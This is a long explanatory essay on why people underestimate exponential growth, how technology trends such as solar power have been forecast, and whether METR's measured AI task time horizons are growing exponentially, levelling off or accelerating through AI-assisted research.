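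Dehaene suggests that people mistake a noisy exponential curve for a quadratic one. On a quadratic curve, each increase is larger than the last by the same amount, while on an exponential curve it is larger by the same factor. The quantity in the earlier worked example doubles every 10 months and stands at 2, 4 and 8 after 10, 20 and 30 months, so it has increased by 2 and then by 4. Someone who sees a quadratic expects it to increase by 6, 8 and 10 next.

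| Months | Straight line from the last increase | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 40 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| 60 | 20 | 32 | 64 |
| 90 | 32 | 74 | 512 |

A person who makes this mistake notices that the curve bends and extends it as a quadratic, but the forecast is only half the true value at month 60 and about a seventh of it at month 90. Ten months ahead, the quadratic is only 2 below the exponential, so a little noise can hide the difference. This pattern fits the COVID-19 forecasts in Banerjee's study, which curved upward but not by enough. It also fits the finding that people who know more mathematics underestimate less, since people can't recognise a type of curve they haven't come across before.

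Noise can't be the whole explanation, because people also underestimated growth in Wagenaar and Sagaria's series, which had none. Those series grew far faster, and people may find such large numbers implausible.

People also seem to have little trouble reading the values on an ordinary graph, but more trouble predicting how the curve will continue. In the experiment in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people who saw growth curves on an ordinary axis got about 90% of the first three questions right. On the next question, which required them to compare the curves and predict their future growth, about 40% chose the wrong answer.

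### Resisting unwelcome conclusions

People may also give low forecasts because they dislike the high ones. In his dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), the business scholar Nathan Meikle considered whether people underestimate AI because they fail to see how fast it will progress or because they refuse to accept it. Meikle and Bonner later concluded in *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) that people do both.

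In the experiment on awareness, participants underestimated what AI would be able to do, which Meikle and Bonner attributed to exponential growth bias. In the experiment on acceptance, participants rejected the unpleasant implications of a rate of technological growth that they had predicted themselves. "We're motivated to believe things we want to have happen," Meikle said in the University of Kansas press release.

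Wishful thinking is only one possible reason for this inconsistency. Someone can predict a growth rate without realising how much growth it adds up to, which is a compounding error rather than wishful thinking. Or they might accept that computers will become a thousand times faster but doubt that this would make computers cleverer than people. To isolate the effect of wishful thinking, an experimenter would have to keep the numbers the same and change only whether people want the outcome.

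Harvey and Reimers did this in their third experiment, though not with AI. They told some participants that a graph showed a company's profits and told others that it showed losses. Forecasts were higher for profits by about 2.5 pixels on average, which is less than half of one period's change on the straight-line graphs, which rose or fell by 6 pixels a period. Even this small difference might not be wishful thinking, because participants could expect managers to try to stop losses. Likewise, a person who expects governments to slow down a frightening technology could give a low forecast without deceiving themselves.

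Dislike of the conclusion can't be the main cause of exponential growth bias. People underestimate how much their savings will grow, though they would presumably be pleased to have more. They also underestimate number series that mean nothing to them. Motivated reasoning may add to the error when the subject is AI, and it could make people reject a correct calculation when shown one. If so, teaching them to calculate compound growth would not be enough.

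### Does any of this apply to super-exponential growth?

Researchers developed these explanations for growth at a constant or falling percentage rate. If people expect growth to be linear or to slow, they plausibly do even worse when the growth rate is rising, but the experiments on exponential growth bias did not test this.

People who have no bias can still underestimate super-exponential growth by making a rate error. In the earlier example of shrinking doublings, the third doubling takes 8.1 months and ends after about 27 months. A forecaster who compounds perfectly from that latest doubling time expects about 134 at month 60, instead of 415. To avoid the error, the forecaster has to notice that doubling times are shrinking, from 10 to 9 to 8.1 months, and the data may be too noisy to show this.

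The closest thing to direct evidence comes from laboratory markets. *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes, 2013) analysed an experiment in which participants repeatedly forecast the price of an asset, and higher forecasts raised the price. Hüsler and colleagues found that the resulting bubbles tended to grow faster than exponentially.

The growth accelerated because the participants expected the price to grow faster as it got higher. If they had expected the latest percentage rise to repeat, the price would have grown exponentially. In the simplest version of their rule, the expected percentage growth rate is proportional to the price, so it doubles when the price doubles. If the price then grows as expected, its speed of growth is k × Q × Q, or k × Q². This is Ord's equation with r equal to 2, which leads to a singularity.

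These participants' forecasts show that people can expect growth to accelerate, rather than follow a straight line or slow down, at least when each rise in the price seems to confirm the last forecast. But the participants were helping to cause the growth they forecast, unlike someone estimating the spread of a disease from a chart. The experiment shows how expectations can produce super-exponential growth, but not whether people would recognise it in a series they had not influenced. There is very little other evidence on that question.

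## How far can a technology trend be extrapolated?

People who continue a rising curve by eye tend to flatten it. Energy modellers with computers and decades of data have made a similar mistake about solar power. According to Energy Bulletin, the International Energy Agency projected in 2000 that the world would have 18 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels by 2020. The actual total was more than 700 GW, about 40 times as much.

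### Solar power and the flat line

The agency's annual World Energy Outlook repeated much the same error for years. The energy analyst Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each edition started from the latest, higher level of annual installations and then held it roughly constant, so projected total capacity grew only linearly. But solar energy had grown by an average of 44% a year for 30 years (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*), which means it doubled about every two years.

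The IEA's 2018 outlook was even more pessimistic. In its main scenario, annual solar installations fell steadily to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By October 2025, the agency expected the world to install nearly 600 GW that year.

Cost projections were wrong in the same direction. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, costs would fall by 23% at the average projected rate, compared with 80% at the actual rate.

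Way and colleagues found that even the scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest innovation had solar costs well above what happened, so weak policy assumptions alone don't explain the error. This weakens the usual defence that these scenarios are projections from stated assumptions, such as government policy, rather than forecasts. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* found in 2016 that the IEA's five-year outlooks, which the agency does call forecasts, had also consistently underestimated the growth of renewable energy.

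Way and colleagues blame limits that modellers set by hand. If a model minimises cost, and solar gets cheaper as more of it is built, the model will project construction faster than anyone could achieve. To prevent this, modellers cap the speed of construction and set a minimum cost. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums. The outlooks therefore went wrong by assuming the wrong rate of change, not by miscalculating how change compounds. They did much better on quantities that change slowly. A review of the editions from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found their projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

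The IEA still expects growth to pause. According to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), it forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar between 2025 and 2030, with a slight dip from 2026 to 2028. If the period includes both 2025 and 2030, the average is 600 GW a year, the same as the 2025 level. Its past forecasts were too low, but this one could be right because those errors don't guarantee that growth will continue.

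People who simply extend the curve have also been wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, extrapolated solar's growth and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar supplied 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh) in 2024, according to Wagenvoort's Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). That is about 2.4% of the roughly 80 PWh of useful energy the world consumes, so solar would have to double three times in three years to reach 20%. Farmer and Lafond, whose main work is on cost, gave the 20% figure without error bars and warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does.

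### Experts against simple formulas

Two formulas have predicted the cost of technologies well in tests. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

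Moore's law and Wright's law usually give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains. For example, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025), the cost of batteries falls by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production grows by 60% a year. At those rates, production doubles about every 18 months and cost falls by 20% a year. The forecasts differ when production growth slows, because Wright's law then predicts a slower fall in cost, while Moore's law predicts the same rate as before.

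The same paper says that the two battery trends point to a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, down from about $100 in 2024. But growth of 60% a year until 2050 would multiply production about 200,000-fold and bring the price to around 30 cents. The $27 forecast must therefore rest on the assumption that growth slows long before 2050, after about four more doublings. That assumption affects the forecast far more than the 28% fall in price per doubling does.

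Experts had expected much slower progress. A curve fitted to 1,100 expert forecasts, cited in the battery paper, reached $100 only around 2050, but the market price reached that level in 2024.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared ranges that experts had given for the costs of six energy technologies with ranges produced by two formulas, Moore's law and Wright's law, from data available in earlier years. The formulas' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often, and their central estimates were closer. For 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas, so the overconfidence that psychologists find with general-knowledge questions seems to affect technology experts too.

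Even the formulas underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the same change helped all six technologies, and their results are closer to one test than to six independent ones. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

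Experts may be more useful when they judge a technology's characteristics rather than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation they need. Researchers then use how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen to project costs. For solar and wind power, 83% to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs.

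### Turning a trend into a prediction interval

Farmer and Lafond study how wrong a simple extrapolation is likely to be. They model the natural logarithm of cost, in which a change of −0.10 is a fall of about 10%, as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm changes by a constant drift, μ, plus a random shock of typical size K. After a shock, the cost continues from its new level and does not tend to return to its old path.

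To make a forecast, they take the average yearly change over the last m years and continue it for another τ years. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the estimated drift is off. If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to K² × τ. The estimated drift is off by about K/√m a year, and over τ years that grows to τ × K/√m. Squaring this and adding it to the first part gives the variance of the forecast error:

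K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when τ is greater than m. So when the forecast horizon is longer than the record, uncertainty about the true trend adds more to the forecast error than future shocks do.

The square root of the variance gives the width of a prediction interval. With shocks as large as solar's, a K of 0.15, a 90% interval has to allow for the cost being higher or lower than the central forecast by these factors:

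| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes on record | 33 yearly changes on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 4.0 |

These factors are too small for real data. They assume K is known, but a forecaster with only five changes has to estimate it. They also assume shocks are independent, but one year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this dependence between shocks. In 2013 a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt, and its price had been falling by about 10% a year. Their corrected formula gives a central forecast of 15 cents for 2030 and a 90% interval from about 3 cents to 82 cents. It therefore implies roughly a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

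They tested the method by going back to each year in the price records of 53 technologies and forecasting up to 20 years ahead from only the six most recent prices at that point. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, and their spread matched the prediction once the correction was applied. Without it, the predicted squared errors were too small by a factor of about two. Using more years of past prices improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 years. Beyond 11 years ahead, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

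The test was easier than real forecasting in some ways. Farmer and Lafond chose the size of the correction to match the errors, though they used a single number for all 53 technologies. They had also removed 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because these showed no significant improvement over their full records. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to remove. Most of the remaining technologies were chemicals, and the main source for their prices was a book published in 1972, just before the oil shocks. The intervals are therefore a better guide to the uncertainty about a technology that will keep improving than to the chance that it stops.

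Way and colleagues applied the Wright's law version of the method to the world's energy system. They estimate about an 80% chance that replacing fossil fuels by around 2050 would cost less than keeping them. Their 95% interval for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. In backtests on solar, wind and batteries, most actual costs fell within the 95% intervals. But the method predicts costs only for a given level of deployment, and the backtests used the actual levels, which a forecaster would not have known in advance.

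### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

Forecasting how much of a technology people will build requires guessing when growth will slow. On a logistic curve, a quantity x with ceiling L has a growth rate of r × (1 − x/L), where r is the rate at the start. If r is 30% a year, growth is still 27% at a tenth of the ceiling and 15% at half of it.

Noise easily hides a drop in yearly growth from 30% to 27%. If yearly growth typically differs from its average by 10 percentage points, an average over n years is uncertain by about 10/√n points. It takes 44 years of data for twice that uncertainty to shrink to 3 points, the size of the drop. But with r at 0.3, the curve goes from a tenth of its ceiling to half in just over seven years.

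Even a computer-fitted S-curve gives an unreliable estimate of a trend's ceiling when only early data are available. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 noisy logistic curves and fitted each one using only its early part. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was only 40% of the true one, and the fitted midpoint was three years too early. The bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. With another common fitting method, the middle half of the ceiling estimates ranged from a fifth of the true value to 20 times it. The fitted growth rate was about right from the start.

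People who fit an S-curve early usually predict that growth will end sooner than it does, even when growth does follow an S-curve. Wagenvoort suggests that this helps explain the low forecasts for renewable energy. That may be true for forecasters who fitted such curves, but the limits that Way and colleagues describe are a more direct explanation for the low forecasts from large energy models.

Real technologies may slow a little earlier than the logistic curve implies. In a study of 120 technologies that had already levelled off, Wagenvoort and colleagues found that a lopsided S-curve fitted best. Its growth rate is r × (1 − (x/L)^(2/3)), so at a tenth of the ceiling growth has slowed by about a fifth, compared with a tenth on the logistic curve. This larger slowdown is easier to detect, though still difficult. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling were typically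 within a factor of two of the outcome, but the study included only technologies that had succeeded well enough to complete a curve.

Solar power's growth still looks almost the same as noisy exponential growth. Wagenvoort and colleagues fitted the lopsided curve and estimated that solar was at between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level. Their 90% interval for its output in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 PWh. The top of that range is about 15 times the 31 PWh of electricity the world generated from all sources in 2024. The shape of the curve can't rule out that much solar power, but considering what people would use the electricity for might.

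### A trend that stopped

The air speed record rose for most of the twentieth century and has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976, when an American spy plane, the SR-71, set it. Scott Alexander uses this example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), an essay on people who expect AI progress to level off. Each generation of engine followed an S-curve, improving until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Together, these S-curves produced the long rise in speed.

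Nobody could have predicted the limit of the airspeed record from its curve, because the record had kept rising after earlier engines reached their limits. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out a ramjet's top speed, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for something faster. Nuclear power also grew quickly and then levelled off, and its rising costs were an obvious warning. Solar's costs, by contrast, fell during the same early phase of growth.

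### Will a trend last about as long again?

Alexander argues that if nobody understands what drives a trend, the best guess is that it will continue for about as long as it already has. He compares this to arriving at a geyser where a sign gives the time since the last eruption. If that was 10 minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is likely, but if it was 100,000 years ago, it would be a remarkable coincidence to arrive just before the next one.

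The argument assumes that we come across a trend at a random point in its life. Suppose it has lasted a years so far and will last T years in all. Then a/T is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The trend has more than y years left only if that fraction is below a/(a + y), so:

Probability of more than y years left = a / (a + y)

When y equals a, the probability is one half, so "as long again" is the median time remaining. The average is infinite. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, seven years before the essay, and gives a 22% chance (2/9) that the trend ends within two years. By the same formula, the 90% interval for the time remaining runs from about four months to 133 years. An interval that wide is a good reason to doubt someone who is sure that a trend is about to end, but it's nearly useless for planning.

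The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start for AI, which would lower the 22% to 18%. Counting from 1956, when the field got its name, would lower it to 3%. Alexander admits that the choice of start date is somewhat arbitrary, and the formula doesn't determine it.

We probably don't come across technology trends at random, either. A visitor arrives at a geyser at a time unrelated to its eruptions, but people start to argue about a technology trend once it has become large and expensive. If trends attract attention late, they will tend to have less time left than the formula implies. Attention can also bring in money that keeps a trend going, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

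Alexander supports the argument mainly with cases in which people predicted the end of a trend too early: the solar projections, United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off, and a disputed S-curve fitted to AI data. Cases in which people wrongly expected a trend to continue would support the opposite conclusion. In 1976, after 73 years of powered flight, the formula would have given even odds that the speed record would keep rising until 2049. That this trend stopped doesn't refute a rule that gives even odds. To test the rule properly, someone would have to choose trends without knowing how they ended and count how many lasted as long again.

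For solar power, the formula gives even odds of another 30 years of growth at 44% a year, which would multiply output about 56,000-fold, to more than a thousand times the useful energy the world consumes today. Hardly anyone who understood those numbers would give the same odds. Alexander agrees that a model of the process is better than the formula when there is one, and for solar even a rough ceiling on output is enough to reject the formula's odds. At its more recent growth rate of about 30% a year, solar would match all of today's useful energy in about 14 years. Unless energy use rises enormously, solar's exponential growth will continue for less than half the time it has already lasted.

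## Is AI progress exponential, levelling off or super-exponential?

The length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024 than before. It shows no sign of levelling off. It is harder to tell whether the growth rate rose once or is still rising, which would make growth super-exponential. A continued rise has become more plausible now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but the most direct evidence comes from one company, which has kept most of it secret.

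### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates of time horizons. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

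Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human working time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If h is one hour and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

METR finds the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of h for the leading systems against their release dates and fitting a straight line. If the logarithm is to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year.

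A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long it can work unattended. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 model had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

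### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months. Its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 systems. The table gives the doubling times for both task sets, with METR's confidence intervals where it published them.

| Systems since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
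| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The starting year affects the answer more than the tasks do. The figure since 2019 didn't change, partly because METR kept the old scores for pre-2023 systems.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) revised METR's measurements again in November 2026. METR added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is about half the original seven months. But it lies inside the interval METR gave in January for systems since 2023, and it is longer than the 89 days for systems since 2024. So the November figure alone is not evidence that growth sped up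 during 2026.

METR knows the doubling time much more precisely than the horizon of any one system. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The new tasks narrowed the interval to between about 3 and 12 hours. These estimates are imprecise because the best systems can do nearly all the tasks, and because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks.

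These errors affect the trend less, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Systematic errors in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the doubling time.

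### One change of pace or continuous acceleration?

The doubling time could have shortened because growth switched to a faster constant rate, because growth keeps accelerating, or because METR changed the tasks. On a logarithmic axis, a single switch looks like two straight lines that meet at an angle, while continuous acceleration looks like a curve that keeps getting steeper. The two are easy to confuse when the data cover a dozen systems and have wide error bars.

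The forecasts differ greatly, though. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows about 415-fold.

The arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in steps before answering, is the best candidate for a single change. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The research group Epoch AI fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models seemed to be driving it. METR's own test in March 2025 had favoured a plain exponential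 over a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, but few reasoning models existed by then.

If reasoning models caused a one-off change, the doubling time should have settled at a new value, but there is some sign that it kept falling for a while. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. However, each year has only a few leading systems, so one unusually good system can change that year's figure considerably. Gradual adoption of reasoning methods would also produce this decline, but the doubling time would then stop falling.

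Changes in the tasks explain part of the fall in doubling time. In METR's January revision, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the systems were mostly the same. On the revised set of tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the revised set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The interval for the old figure includes 131 days, but it allows for a completely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks stayed the same.

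The unit of measurement can also distort the apparent pace of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in February 2025. Some of the fast growth between them may be due to how little difficulty rises with task length up to about 30 minutes.

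The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then, which lies entirely above it. In the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Two systems are a weak basis for a trend, but this rate agrees well with the November figure.

A different worry is that the tasks resemble what AI companies train their systems to do. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity competitions and machine-learning engineering, fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading systems, so one or two extra successes could raise a system's horizon noticeably. If companies train harder on this kind of work each year, horizons will grow faster on METR's tasks than on other work.

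### An S-curve and the models that came after it

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data fitted a levelling-off curve at least as well as an exponential one. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, was 6 June 2025. By this fit, growth had already been slowing for eight months when the preprint appeared on 9 February 2026.

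A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The leading systems just before and after that point, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes.

METR had already published a score above that ceiling in December 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, though the interval included 200. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end of that interval is more than one and a half times the ceiling. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and in the same update gave its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

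The S-curve had looked convincing because it passed close to the points, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to logarithms. On a scale of minutes, missing GPT-5's horizon by 20 minutes counts far more than a tenfold error on a system with a horizon of 30 seconds. The fit therefore depended mostly on the last few systems, whose horizons had each risen by a similar number of minutes. The S-curve also had one more adjustable number than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable and that they tested the curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

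They also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially for a time, much as the air speed record kept rising with successive engines, and levels off after the last turning point. The fitted model put the turning point for basic ability in November 2024 and predicted one for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, growth continues only if another breakthrough arrives in time. METR's November update still found exponential growth on tasks that a computer can score, though a slowdown that began in June might not have shown up clearly by then.

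Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They did not present either curve as a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Opus 4.6 exceeded their ceiling, which disproved it but did not make exponential forecasts any less fragile. METR avoids logistic fits because a ceiling estimated from early data is unreliable, as Wagenvoort also found.

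The scores that exceeded the ceiling aren't good evidence of acceleration either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the existing trend at 50% success, well within the error bars, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Most forecasts of super-exponential progress rely on a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: better AI systems do more research work, this work adds to a company's total research effort, and more effort produces better AI systems.

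The loop produces super-exponential growth only if its links combine so that doubling AI capability more than doubles the speed of progress. In an invented example, doubling the capability of a company's AI gives it four times as much research labour. Experiments also need computing power, so with the same computers, total research effort rises only 2.5-fold. The easiest improvements are already gone, so the speed of progress rises 2.2-fold. Because this is more than double, r in Ord's equation is above 1 and growth is super-exponential. If a shortage of computing power held the rise in effort to 1.8-fold, the speed would less than double, and the loop by itself would produce growth slower than exponential.

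AI can therefore make research much faster without setting off an explosion. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even if the feedback loop were too weak to keep progress accelerating. On a logarithmic axis, this speed-up would appear as another single increase in slope.

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow super-exponentially even without this loop. A person who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year project, so each doubling could be easier than the last. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report strong disagreement about how far this holds, which they say can lead to vastly different predictions. Fithian's results give the argument little support so far. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length seems to add about the same difficulty, though METR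 has few tasks at the lengths where the argument is most plausible.

### Is Anthropic progressing twice as fast?

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on its training runs, computing use and unreleased models' scores, and let it interview staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

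Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. They calculate that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches 2^0.8 (1.74). Other causes would then supply a factor of about 1.15, for a total speedup of 2.

The public part of the case relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A steady rise in this score corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons, so if the score rose twice as fast, time horizons would double in about half the time.

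A sudden jump at Mythos could explain the higher average rate among the models Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they also show faster progress after the jump. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that they also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which is a smaller acceleration than METR's central estimate.

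Whether the 80% figure is right depends partly on what caused the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". That could be consistent with the 80% figure if AI's contribution grew quickly in the months after Mythos Preview. But if people produced the jump, and the jump accounts for a good part of the faster average, AI's share would be below 80%.

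Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to combine it. A doubling time of four months would fall to about three months at the low end of the 1.3 to 3 range, and to about six weeks at the high end. A change in METR's tasks could hide the smaller drop.

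Even a firm estimate of 2 would not show that growth is super-exponential, because the ratio compares two periods and a single change of pace could produce it. To show continuous acceleration, METR would have to find that the rate kept rising within the later period, which had lasted only a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

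Davidson thinks the finding supports the first link of the loop most strongly, since a moderate gain in capability produced a large gain in research labour. It also counts against the view that computing power limits research so much that extra labour hardly helps, because labour seems to have doubled the pace even though computing power was growing no faster than before. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. Davidson concludes that the loop "still could go either way".

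OpenAI's experience also suggests that research activity grows faster than progress. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers writing code faster and running more experiments with the help of AI agents, but says overall progress probably won't speed up as much. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Shorter tasks inside the companies

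In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) objects that the usual curves of AI progress describe benchmarks, and that real work in AI companies looks quite different. METR's tasks are too easy to measure the newest systems properly, so forecasters estimate those systems' time horizons from the Epoch index. Naam compared such estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's, for the same models.

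For the leading system on 1 September, Naam reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Anyone who expects, based on a curve, that an AI system will work through a day of real research with 80% reliability is likely to be disappointed.

The gap depends a lot on the success rate, though. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, uses the same OpenAI data to report that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, so the 50% horizon may not be far from two hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model). Some real tasks are also impossible as stated. If one in five were, no system could succeed more than 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon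 would be close to zero however capable it was. METR, by contrast, removes tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring.

A gap of this kind concerns the level of AI capability and is little evidence about the growth rate. If the time horizon for real work is always 1/33 of the estimates, it is five doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work reaches each horizon 18 months later but grows just as fast.

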